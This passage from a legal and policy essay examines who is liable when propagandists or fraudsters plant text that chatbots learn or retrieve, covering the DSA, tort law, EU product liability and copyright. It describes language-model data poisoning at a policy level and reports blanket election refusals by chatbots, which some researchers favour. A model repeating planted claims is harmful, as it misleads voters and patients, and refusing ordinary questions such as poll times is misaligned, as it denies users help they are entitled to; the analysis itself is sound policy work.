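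Unvetted researchers, including those at non-profit groups, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. It isn't obvious what this covers for a chatbot, since each answer appears only to the person who asked. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues had to build their own software to submit prompts and copy the replies for *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots handled elections in 2024. If the right covers that kind of automated testing, OpenAI couldn't simply block it.

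### The search function or the whole chatbot

OpenAI's user figures and the legal definition both concern search, but the Commission designated "ChatGPT" and did not obviously limit the designation to its search function. Lawyers disagree about how the designation affects ordinary conversation and the data behind it.

On a narrow reading, the duties apply only when a user is searching. Stan, following a report in Politico, gives the example of a local election, where a request to name the candidates should now fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Dividing a product this way has some precedent, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages. Barata would go further and separate tools that help people search from tools that deliver "elaborated answers", even when those answers began with a search. That distinction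 is hard to reconcile with Article 3(j), under which results can be in any format.

On a broad reading, Article 34 covers much more, because it includes a service's "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of these. Even if it isn't, they would examine everything from training data to the ranking of sources, since all of it affects the quality of the information users receive. The Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system". Article 34 also requires a provider to consider its data-related practices. The drafters probably meant the data companies collect about users, but the wording is broad enough to include training data.

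The way ChatGPT works also favours a broad reading. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that users no longer have to select a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when a question needs the live web. Two people could ask almost the same question, and one could get an answer from a search while the other gets one from the model's weights. On the narrow reading, the law would protect only the first person, and OpenAI could shrink its obligations by making ChatGPT search less often. The comparison with Snapchat doesn't remove this problem, because private messages are separate from a public feed, whereas the same chatbot produces both kinds of answer, often within one conversation.

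There is a good case for including training data in the assessment, at least where it affects search answers. A model that has already learned a planted claim from hundreds of websites may give more weight to a fetched page that repeats the claim and less to one that corrects it. Leaving out training data would therefore omit a likely cause of bad search results. Neither the Commission nor a court has yet decided whether OpenAI must also assess conversations that don't involve search.

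Recital 118 of the AI Act, which Stanusch and colleagues quote, concerns models built into very large platforms and search engines. It presumes that their developers meet the AI Act's corresponding risk duties by following the DSA, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI might want to rely on this presumption, but it could hardly do so for ordinary chat while also arguing that ordinary chat is outside the DSA.

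### One claim found by search and one learned in training

The difference would matter to a Belgian who asked ChatGPT in the spring of 2027 whether Zelenskyy really told De Wever that Ukraine was running out of soldiers.

If ChatGPT searched, found several Pravda pages and confirmed the story, linking to those pages, the DSA would clearly apply. One wrong answer would not be a breach. The Commission would ask whether OpenAI had considered that a network might fill a data void with copies of one story, whether it had tested for this in Dutch and French, and what it had done about the results. OpenAI could exclude networks that governments have publicly identified. It could also count twenty copies of an article as one source, or tell the user that no independent outlet had confirmed the call.

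If ChatGPT gave the same answer from its weights, the user would see no link, and on the narrow reading OpenAI would have had no duty to prevent it. On the broad reading, OpenAI would have had to assess the risk and take proportionate measures. Retraining a model to remove one invented phone call would not be proportionate, but filtering the data for the next model might be. OpenAI could also have ChatGPT search whenever somebody asks about a recent event. The model might then find a correction, but searching would also expose the user to any planted pages online that day.

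OpenAI's own records would presumably show whether ChatGPT had searched before it answered.

### The rule against general monitoring

Even on the broadest reading, the DSA doesn't require OpenAI to check every page that ChatGPT opens. Article 8, quoted in Prighter's *No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations*, rules out any "general obligation to monitor" what intermediaries transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30* reproduces the accompanying recital, which says that no such duty may arise in practice either. Authorities can still issue orders about specific cases.

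A French regulator could therefore order a search engine to remove a particular illegal page, but no government could require it to fact-check its whole index. The duty to reduce risks falls somewhere between these two cases. A company can block a published list of domains without examining individual pages. To recognise every unlabelled translation of an RT article, its software would have to inspect almost everything. A regulator that required this would probably break Article 8, but OpenAI could still choose to do it.

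Article 8 offers much less protection for training data. It protects companies that pass on or store other people's information, whereas a developer collects training data for its own use. If OpenAI successfully argued that training was outside the DSA, it would have trouble using Article 8 to resist a filtering duty in another law.

### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

Much of the practical detail on disinformation is in a voluntary code. Companies agreed to the first version in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022, and it became an official code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025. Its commitments include stopping disinformation sites from earning advertising money, acting against fake accounts and bots, and working with fact-checkers and researchers. Each company chooses which ones to accept and for which services.

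Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were signatories to the code when it gained its new status. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were not, and X had left in 2023. The AI companies that had signed therefore did so mostly because they also run search engines or social networks. Signing also did not guarantee that a company would adopt all the code's measures. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results, although the code had envisaged this.

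The code does have some legal weight for very large services. Auditors check whether signatories have kept their commitments, and under Recital 104 the Commission may take into account a company's unexplained refusal to join. The Commission could now invite OpenAI to join. The code was written mainly with social media and deepfakes in mind, but signatories already exchange information about manipulation on their services. They could also share the addresses of grooming networks, which would help a company that is good at building models but has little experience tracking propaganda.

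### Other chatbots

ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to receive its own designation, but some competitors were already at least partly covered. Microsoft's Copilot falls under the DSA as part of Bing, which the Commission designated in April 2023. Google's AI summaries appear within Google Search, also a designated search engine. Gemini's status is less certain because people generally use it at a separate address, though Stanusch and colleagues think Google's duties might still extend to it as a related system. Grok is built into X, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after Grok generated sexualised images of real people. Meta AI is available inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all very large platforms.

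Claude and Mistral's Vibe are the clearest examples of chatbots that search the web without belonging to a very large platform or search engine. The law firm Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants with live search to study ChatGPT's designation closely. The threshold spares smaller companies an expense estimated on Verfassungsblog at between $150 million and €260 million for one large platform. But a poisoned page can reach a small chatbot as easily as a large one, and smaller companies do not have to assess that risk.

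Copilot's record suggests that being covered by the DSA doesn't ensure steady protection. In 2024 Stanusch and colleagues sent it 100 questions about the European and American elections, in ten languages, twice each. Microsoft had recently added a filter that made Copilot refuse such questions, after Dutch journalists and researchers showed that it would help plan disinformation campaigns. Copilot refused 93% of the English questions about the European election but only 23% of the Greek ones. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of the test three months later, refusals in English had dropped from 90% to 30%.

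In a smaller test, Gemini refused nearly all election questions and ChatGPT refused hardly any. Stanusch and colleagues prefer consistent refusal on critical topics unless companies have other effective safeguards. Refusal is a crude remedy because a voter who asks when the polls close gets no answer, but it prevents a chatbot from repeating planted claims about a candidate. The test did not include planted material, so it can't show how many such claims the refusals stopped.

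### How quickly the Commission acts

The DSA's rules allow for a fast response, but the Commission has usually enforced them slowly. Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations typically last 18 to 24 months. The Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and let it reply, which is fair but slow. A false story about a candidate may have its effect within a few days.

Romania is the most serious example. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The Commission opened a case against TikTok within two weeks, but the case was still undecided when Romanians voted again in May 2025. The Commission had also opened a case against Meta over deceptive advertising and disinformation in April 2024, about five weeks before the European elections began, and had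 not decided it by the time they ended.

In December 2025, two years after opening its case against X, the Commission fined the company €120 million over its paid blue check marks, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers. It postponed its decision on information manipulation. The breaches it penalized are easier to prove, because an official can check whether an archive works. Showing that a company's measures against propaganda were inadequate requires deciding what would have been adequate.

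The Commission has also asked about generative AI specifically. In March 2024 it requested information from Bing, Google Search and six social media services about the risks to elections. In May it demanded internal documents on Copilot that Microsoft had not supplied. Stanusch and colleagues note that the companies' answers are not public and that no formal investigation of Copilot followed.

In a much quicker case, which the Commission opened in April 2024, TikTok took 105 days to withdraw a feature that rewarded users for watching videos and make a binding promise not to bring it back. The remedy was easy to define, and TikTok could carry it out by switching the feature off. A demand that OpenAI block a published list of propaganda domains would be similarly simple, unlike a demand that it make ChatGPT's answers about the war more reliable.

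RSF published its call for an investigation of OpenAI just as the designation came through. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), RSF wants the Commission to determine how far OpenAI is violating its obligation to prevent systemic disinformation risks. The Commission does not appear to have opened such an investigation. RSF ran its chatbot tests before OpenAI had that obligation, so the tests could not establish a breach of Article 34 or 35. Repeating them in February 2027 would provide much stronger evidence. Any case against Claude or Vibe would probably have to rely on the broadcasting ban, which national authorities enforce.

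The public may have to wait longer to see how OpenAI has dealt with planted material. A very large service doesn't have to publish its risk assessment until after the audit. The first companies under these rules completed their assessments in August 2023 and published them in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would become public around April 2028.

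## The case for lawsuits: tort and product liability

Fines under the AI Act or the DSA go to public funds, not to the people harmed by a poisoned model. Tort law lets people sue for harm that others wrongly cause them, and its supporters would have judges decide case by case who should bear the loss. A judge can examine the company's filters, the planted pages and the injury in a particular case, while a legislator writing a rule about planted text has to guess how developers will gather data in five years.

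Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law already applies to AI developers, so nobody has to wait for a new statute. They also think companies would find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. If they had to choose, though, they would probably prefer regulation, with lawsuits to fill the gaps.

Planted text could lead to three kinds of lawsuit. The victim could sue the poisoner or the developer, and the developer could sue the poisoner.

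### Suing the poisoner

Suppose the remedy seller's fake case reports about headaches also reach a general chatbot. A woman in Ohio asks it about a sudden, violent headache, reads that such headaches are rarely serious, and stays home. She has a brain bleed and survives with permanent injuries.

Her most obvious claim against the seller is fraud. A fraud plaintiff must normally have relied on the defendant's lie, and she never saw the reports. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, a liar is also liable to people who hear the lie second-hand, if the liar had reason to expect that someone would pass it on. A poisoner who writes for crawlers expects the lie to be passed on. She would still have to find the seller and show that the reports led to the chatbot's answer, and the seller would need enough money to pay her.

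The developer's loss is the cost of finding the planted text and repairing the model. No developer appears to have sued a poisoner to recover it, but after Russian hackers broke into its servers in 2016, the US Democratic National Committee (DNC) sued on the claims a developer would likely bring. According to JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses DNC lawsuit against Trump campaign and Russian agents* (2019), these included conversion (taking or destroying someone's property), trespass to chattels (interfering with it) and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits as well as prosecutions.

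These claims suit a break-in better than poisoned text on a web page. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and California's Supreme Court rejected the company's trespass claim because the messages had not damaged its computers or stopped them working. A developer could point to its retraining bill as damage, but the poisoner would answer, as in a computer crime trial, that the developer's own crawler fetched the page. The developer would have a much better case against a data supplier that had promised clean text in a contract and delivered planted text.

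### When the poisoner is a state

Countries generally cannot be sued in each other's courts, a rule called sovereign immunity. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act sets out the exceptions. The DNC tested two of them in *Democratic Nat. Committee v. Russian Federation* (2019), when it sued Russia, WikiLeaks, Donald Trump's campaign and several individuals over the hack. Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case. According to Fortune (2019), he considered Russia the "primary wrongdoer" but immune.

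One exception covers wrongful acts that cause injury in the United States. Courts apply it only if the "entire tort" took place there, and Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2019) explains that the Russians planned the hack abroad and carried out at least some of it there. The other exception covers a state's commercial activity, but Koeltl reasoned that an illegal military cyberattack is not commercial.

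Wolfe (2019) quotes the judge's conclusion that "the remedies for hostile actions by foreign governments are state actions", such as sanctions. Letters Blogatory considers the ruling clearly correct but adds that the courts will not provide a remedy if the government fails to act.

A suit over grooming would be even weaker. The hackers entered servers in the United States, whereas a state that publishes on a Russian server waits for an American crawler to visit. The statute's exception for wrongful acts also excludes claims of libel, misrepresentation and deceit, which best describe planted falsehoods. A state that buys an American domain name is engaging in commerce, but the victim would be suing over the propaganda rather than the purchase.

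Tigerweb is a company, so it is not automatically immune. American law extends immunity to a company if a foreign state owns most of it or if it acts as an organ of that state. Evidence that Tigerweb works for the Kremlin helps a claimant to show its purpose, but alleging too close a connection might give Tigerweb an immunity defence.

Koeltl also dismissed the claims against WikiLeaks and the Trump campaign. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that he found they could not be liable for merely spreading material the Russians had stolen. An American who republished Pravda articles without helping to plan the operation would rely on this ruling. The comparison is imperfect, because the stolen emails were genuine and American law protects some false speech less than true speech.

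### Negligence by the developer

The woman in Ohio will probably sue the chatbot's developer, because it can be found and can pay damages. To win in negligence, she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this duty already exposes AI developers to considerable liability. But American courts have been reluctant to apply it to published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people nearly died after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A developer would cite this case, but a user injured by a chatbot's answer could respond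 that Putnam had distributed somebody else's book, while the chatbot composed the answer to her question.

Breach means failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the federal judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of what is reasonable. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). When a precaution only reduces the risk, B is compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

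Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening the training data costs $2 million, that a successful poisoning would cause $500 million of harm, and that screening cuts the chance of one from 1% to 0.4%. Screening then prevents 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million, in expected loss. That is more than it costs, so omitting it is negligent. If screening cuts the chance only to 0.8%, it prevents only $1 million in expected loss, and the developer may reasonably skip it. The table also includes a cheaper precaution, again with invented numbers, of blocking a published list of propaganda domains.

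| Precaution | Cost | Chance of harm falls from 1% to | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening that works well | $2 million | 0.4% | $3 million | Yes |
| Screening that works poorly | $2 million | 0.8% | $1 million | No |
| Blocking a published list | $50,000 | 0.9% | $500,000 | Yes |

The burden includes losses to users as well as the developer's expenses. If the better screening also threw out honest articles worth $1.5 million to users, its full cost would be $3.5 million, and omitting it would no longer be negligent. Tilde accepted a loss of this kind when it filtered its Russian data.

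Nobody has reliable figures for P or L, and juries seldom do the calculation. They hear about what other companies do and what the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence. A developer that trained on domains its competitors routinely block would have to explain why it used them.

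Causation has a factual part and a legal part. To prove the factual part, the woman has to show that the planted reports produced the answer, which is itself a technical problem. She must also show that the precaution the developer left out would probably have stopped them. Screening that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.4% prevents six poisonings in ten, so it would more likely than not have prevented hers. Blocking the sites on the list prevents only one in ten. So the developer could win even if it was negligent in ignoring the list, unless she could show that the remedy seller's site was on it.

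The legal question is whether the poisoner's wrongdoing excuses a careless developer. Courts used to say that a third party's deliberate wrong breaks the causal chain between a careless defendant and the injury. The modern American trend, as described by van der Merwe and colleagues, is that a third party's misuse rules out liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. The Restatement goes further and denies the defendant this excuse if the risk of the wrongdoing is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a guard who leaves a bank vault open can't escape liability by blaming the robber. Screening training data is meant to protect against poisoning, so a developer that unreasonably failed to screen could hardly use the poisoner as an excuse.

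Before 2025, developers could more easily have argued that poisoning was unforeseeable. Since then, researchers have publicised the Pravda network, American security agencies have issued advice on poisoned web data, and developers have written about filtering it. A court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen this general kind of harm, not the specific fake reports about headaches.

The order of events also matters. Most arguments about third parties and AI concern a criminal who misuses a finished model, so the developer acts first. When a model learns planted text in training, the poisoner acts first and the developer then chooses to train on the text, so the poisoner does not come between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Retrieval is closer to the usual pattern, because someone can publish a page after the chatbot's release.

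Judges can still reject such claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and note that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought allowing the suits was socially undesirable. Courts in different states could easily disagree about whether developers are liable.

Finally, the injury must be of a kind that negligence law compensates. Brain damage qualifies, but the law compensates purely financial loss and emotional distress only in limited circumstances. Someone who sold shares in a company after a chatbot repeated planted rumours about it would therefore probably recover nothing from the chatbot's developer.

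### What courts have decided about AI

No reported case appears to involve a chatbot that harmed someone by repeating planted text. The closest decisions concern falsehoods that AI systems apparently generated on their own, and injuries that followed long conversations with chatbots.

On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. The judges treated them as Google's own content and denied Google the protection that the DSA gives to companies that store or find other people's material. According to PPC Land, they reasoned that the summaries were in Google's own words and made claims found in none of the sources, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy.

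Planted text would change at least one of these points, because the false claim would appear in the linked pages. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the AI "rewrites and judges results", which would apply to planted pages too. But the victim could in theory sue whoever wrote the pages, so the argument that the victim had no other remedy would depend on whether that person could be found and taken to court.

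The Munich court ordered Google to stop but did not award damages. German law doesn't require fault for such an order. That suits poisoning cases well, because a developer deceived by poisoned data could still have to stop repeating the false claim. However, the ruling is only an interim injunction (Vetrugno 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), and Google has said it will appeal.

American defamation law requires fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced an embezzlement claim. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown negligence.

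In a similar case, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google because he says its chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit but left its new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

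A public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, focuses on Starbuck's unusual theory of how to prove this. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says the chatbot's own answers confirmed it. Adams would not rule the theory out before Google had handed over any evidence. The theory seems unlikely to succeed, because chatbots often produce made-up explanations of their own behaviour.

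Malice would be even harder to prove if an outsider had planted the accusations, since the developer would not have known about them. But if the victim told the developer which pages were false and the chatbot kept repeating their accusations, the developer could no longer claim not to know. The developer might instead invoke Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from liability for other people's words, at least where the chatbot had only quoted the page.

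The product cases are about physical harm. The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after he killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge allowed her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product, but only where the claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Several suits against OpenAI are still pending.

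The distinction in *Garcia* makes it harder for a victim of poisoning to sue over the planted claim about headaches, because that claim is an idea the chatbot expressed. The woman in Ohio would have a stronger case if she sued over the missing filter, or over the chatbot giving emergency medical advice without checking a reliable source.

### Negligence or strict liability

Some scholars think victims should not have to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and in part to defective products. Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson favour forms of strict liability for advanced AI, and Catherine Sharkey has proposed a products liability framework, with a focus on medical devices.

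In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead. He argues that a duty of reasonable care is flexible enough for models with many different uses, while the alternatives were designed for narrower situations. Products liability, for example, may not cover a model that its developer gives away or uses only internally. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also favour negligence, while Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi would hold developers to a professional standard, as the law does with doctors.

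Strict liability mainly changes who pays for the poisonings that reasonable care would not have stopped. In the invented example, screening that works well still leaves a 0.4% chance of a $500 million loss, or $2 million in expected harm. The victims bear that loss under negligence, because the developer was careful, while the developer bears it under strict liability. The developer has the same reason to screen under both rules, because spending $2 million saves $3 million in expected damages.

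Supporters of strict liability can fairly say that the company earning money from the model should pay for the harm, since it can insure itself or raise its prices more easily than an injured patient can pay for treatment. Ramakrishnan's main reply is that a developer that has to pay for every harm, but receives only part of the benefit its model provides, may withhold useful functions, for example by refusing all medical questions. This objection is serious for a general chatbot but weaker for a triage system that a hospital pays for.

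Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law needs fixing. He would extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm, where a model behaves in a way that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone. Dangerous advice about a violent headache might count as such a malfunction, but a mistaken claim about the war in Ukraine almost certainly wouldn't.

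Ramakrishnan also notes that liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a company searches its data for planted text and finds some, it creates evidence that the next claimant can use. It can avoid creating that evidence by not searching, although a court can still ask what a reasonable company would have found. He concludes that regulators or independent experts must make sure developers investigate.

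### The new European rules on defective products

The EU imposes strict liability for defective products, and from next week its rules will expressly include software. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected that date from 9 December, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers who follow the directive. Older products stay under the old law unless a later update or the system's own learning changes them substantially.

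Member states must pass their own laws to give effect to the directive, and many are late. Lanphear and colleagues counted three that had finished by September: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had yet to send a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A claimant in a late country generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

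The directive treats AI systems, including those used over the internet, as products and their developers as manufacturers. But it also says that "information" is not a product. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case about an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

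A developer will argue that a chatbot's answer about headaches is advice of the same kind, while the patient will argue that the defect is in the software that generated it. It isn't clear who would win. The patient at the hospital in Lyon has a stronger case, because the triage software put the patient at the back of the queue rather than just offering information.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and a vulnerability can itself make a product defective. Once a company has to comply with the AI Act's rule against data poisoning, a breach could lead a court to presume a defect. A patient harmed by a triage system doesn't have to wait for that rule, because the public can already expect such a system to recognise an emergency. A manufacturer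 also can't make an unsafe product safe by adding a warning, so a notice that the AI may make mistakes would not be enough.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a defect and the act of a third party, such as the poisoner, together cause the damage. The patient could collect full damages from the vendor, which could then try to recover the money from the remedy seller. If the vendor had built its system on another company's defective model, the patient could sue either company for the full amount. An American developer's importer or authorised representative in the EU could be liable too.

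The directive also makes the case easier to prove. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of its training data. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, for instance because they would have to explain how an AI system works internally, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Finland and Sweden plan to drop the word "excessive" from their versions, which Lanphear and colleagues think could encourage claimants to sue there.

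Companies keep some defences, including one for defects that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed. A developer could not use this defence if a few test questions about headaches would have exposed the defect, even if no known method finds every planted page, because the defect is in the product. Finland doesn't allow this defence. A company also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software still under the company's control, as online chatbots usually are.

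The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. It compensates individuals only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, and it excludes purely professional property and data for professional use. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't count by themselves, and harm to reputation isn't listed. Neither the hospital nor the developer of a poisoned model could use the directive to recover its own costs.

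### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under national rules on fault. It would have given them access to evidence and allowed courts to presume a causal link in some cases, which could have helped with losses that the product rules do not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

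Some members of the European Parliament want it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a debate in October in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. That is a weak answer for an injured person, because the AI Act contains no right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei also discusses the problem of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. A new law could settle who has to produce the evidence, but a claimant would still have to prove a loss.

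### Harms without a plaintiff

Grooming for political ends seldom creates such a claimant. Suppose a chatbot convinces 100,000 Belgians that Zelenskyy told De Wever Ukraine was running out of soldiers, and some vote differently as a result. They have no medical bills or damaged property. Each has a false belief, which tort law doesn't treat as an injury by itself, and most will never learn that it was false.

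An American voter who sued in federal court would also need an injury of their own, not one shared with the whole electorate. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that tort law is poorly equipped to deal with election interference and damage to the information people rely on, and they recommend regulation for both.

A candidate could sue over planted lies about their conduct, and might win damages for a ruined reputation. To also recover for the lost election, they would have to show how many people changed their votes because of a chatbot. The candidate would have no claim if the planted text was about the war, immigration or the economy. Ukrainians as a group could not sue for defamation in an American court either, because courts there generally reject such claims on behalf of large groups.

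A court hearing a tort claim has to find that someone suffered a loss. Romania's constitutional court didn't need to find a voter who had suffered one when it annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, because it was protecting the vote itself.

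## The case of rights holders: copyright, and poisoning as self-defence

A newspaper whose website a propagandist has copied can sue without identifying a voter who was deceived, because copying its articles infringes its copyright and using its name and logo infringes its trademark.

Other rights holders poison data themselves, which they regard as self-defence. Artists alter their pictures, and some publishers plant errors in their articles, to spoil AI models that companies train on their work without permission. Anyone drafting a law against data poisoning would have to decide whether to treat them like Tigerweb.

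### Cloned newspapers

On 1 December 2023 somebody registered the address leparisien.re and put up a copy of the website of the French newspaper Le Parisien. According to EU DisinfoLab (2024), a group that studies influence campaigns, the newspaper complained to the French domain registry four days later, won on 30 January and took over the address two weeks after that.

Many registries settle such disputes through a standard arbitration procedure that takes at most 60 days. The newspaper has to show that the address is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A faster procedure for obvious cases takes about 21 days, but it isn't available for .com addresses.

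The newspaper can also send a takedown notice to the company hosting the clone. Normally only the copyright owner or its representative can do this, so a researcher who spots the site has to alert the newspaper. EU DisinfoLab warns that the result depends on where the host is and how responsive it is. Sessa and Raquel note in *The Doppelganger case* that French and German media took legal action against Doppelgänger, but that the campaign was still running, and even expanding, in June 2023.

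Trademark claims work only against imitation. Doppelgänger also ran sites under names of its own, such as Recent Reliable News, a name no newspaper owns. The Justice Department distinguished these sites from the clones when it seized the domains.

### Rewritten and republished articles

Some propagandists copy a news outlet's articles but not its logo. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, very likely run by John Mark Dougan with support from Russian military intelligence. Its operators use a language model to rewrite articles from real outlets. In 2024 the sources included Breitbart, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner, according to Recorded Future (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Russian Network Pushes Fake Political News* also lists the BBC, Al-Jazeera and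 La Croix.

Rewriting weakens the copyright claim, because copyright protects an author's wording and arrangement but not the facts. A version that follows the original sentence by sentence probably still infringes, while a loose summary probably doesn't. The operators sometimes leave evidence of the rewriting. One published story still had a model's closing note about "this rewrite" at the bottom.

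A bigger problem is that the copied articles mostly serve to disguise the sites as ordinary news outlets. Of 35 American-themed sites that Recorded Future identified in April 2025, 29 had republished ordinary news and had not yet carried any of CopyCop's own fabrications. Those fabrications are original works, so any copyright in them belongs to the propagandist. The New York Post could demand the removal of its rewritten crime reports but not of a fabricated story about Zelenskyy on the same site. Enough complaints might persuade a host to drop the whole site, which is probably the best a newspaper can hope for.

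Copyright is weaker still against the Pravda network, because few of its sources would want to complain. EDMO found that the network republished reputable sources only "on rare occasions", when they had printed something favourable to Russia. TASS could object to the network copying its articles, but it has no reason to, since the network brings them to readers TASS can no longer easily reach. If TASS has agreed to the copying, there is no infringement, and nobody else can sue in its place.

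Radio Prima is one of the few outsiders with a possible claim. It presumably owns its short item about Zelenskyy's phone call, and translating a text without permission normally infringes copyright. It could therefore complain about any Pravda site that translated the item rather than just retelling it, although Radio Prima itself published the story in the first place.

### The right to opt out of mining

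Copyright also affects what developers may collect. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right to mine it. For material on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable, for example an instruction to crawlers in a site's robots.txt file. Research organisations have a separate exception, from which rights holders cannot opt out. The AI Act requires developers to have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' reservations under Article 4.

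Lawyers have argued for years about whether training a language model counts as mining. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian web publisher is suing over Google's chatbot Gemini, and the case has reached the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discussed them anyway and reasoned that training involves copying but that the mining exception can cover it. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

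If the judges agree, a developer that respects opt-outs can lawfully train on most of the open web, including the Pravda sites. Their pages are free to read, and operators who want crawlers to visit have no reason to opt out. The two conditions determine whether the developer may copy a text, regardless of its accuracy, author or purpose. A paid licence likewise only permits copying, unless the buyer also gets a promise about the integrity of the data, as Penningtons recommends.

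The opt-out may even lower the average quality of the pages left for training. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites research showing that rights holders are more likely to hold back valuable material than the rest. A reservation on a publisher's own site also doesn't carry over to copies of the text elsewhere. A developer could honour the BBC's opt-out and still train on CopyCop's slanted rewrites of BBC articles.

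Szpunar was stricter about retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that a chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights by fetching their articles and reusing them in its answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) says this can happen when an answer lets people skip the article or when scraping gets past a paywall. Anyone may still repeat facts, and in practice this extends to invented ones, so a chatbot that restates a planted claim in its own words would not infringe anyone's rights. If chatbot providers respond by fetching fewer articles from publishers that might sue, they could come to rely more on sites that would never sue.

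### How Glaze and Nightshade work

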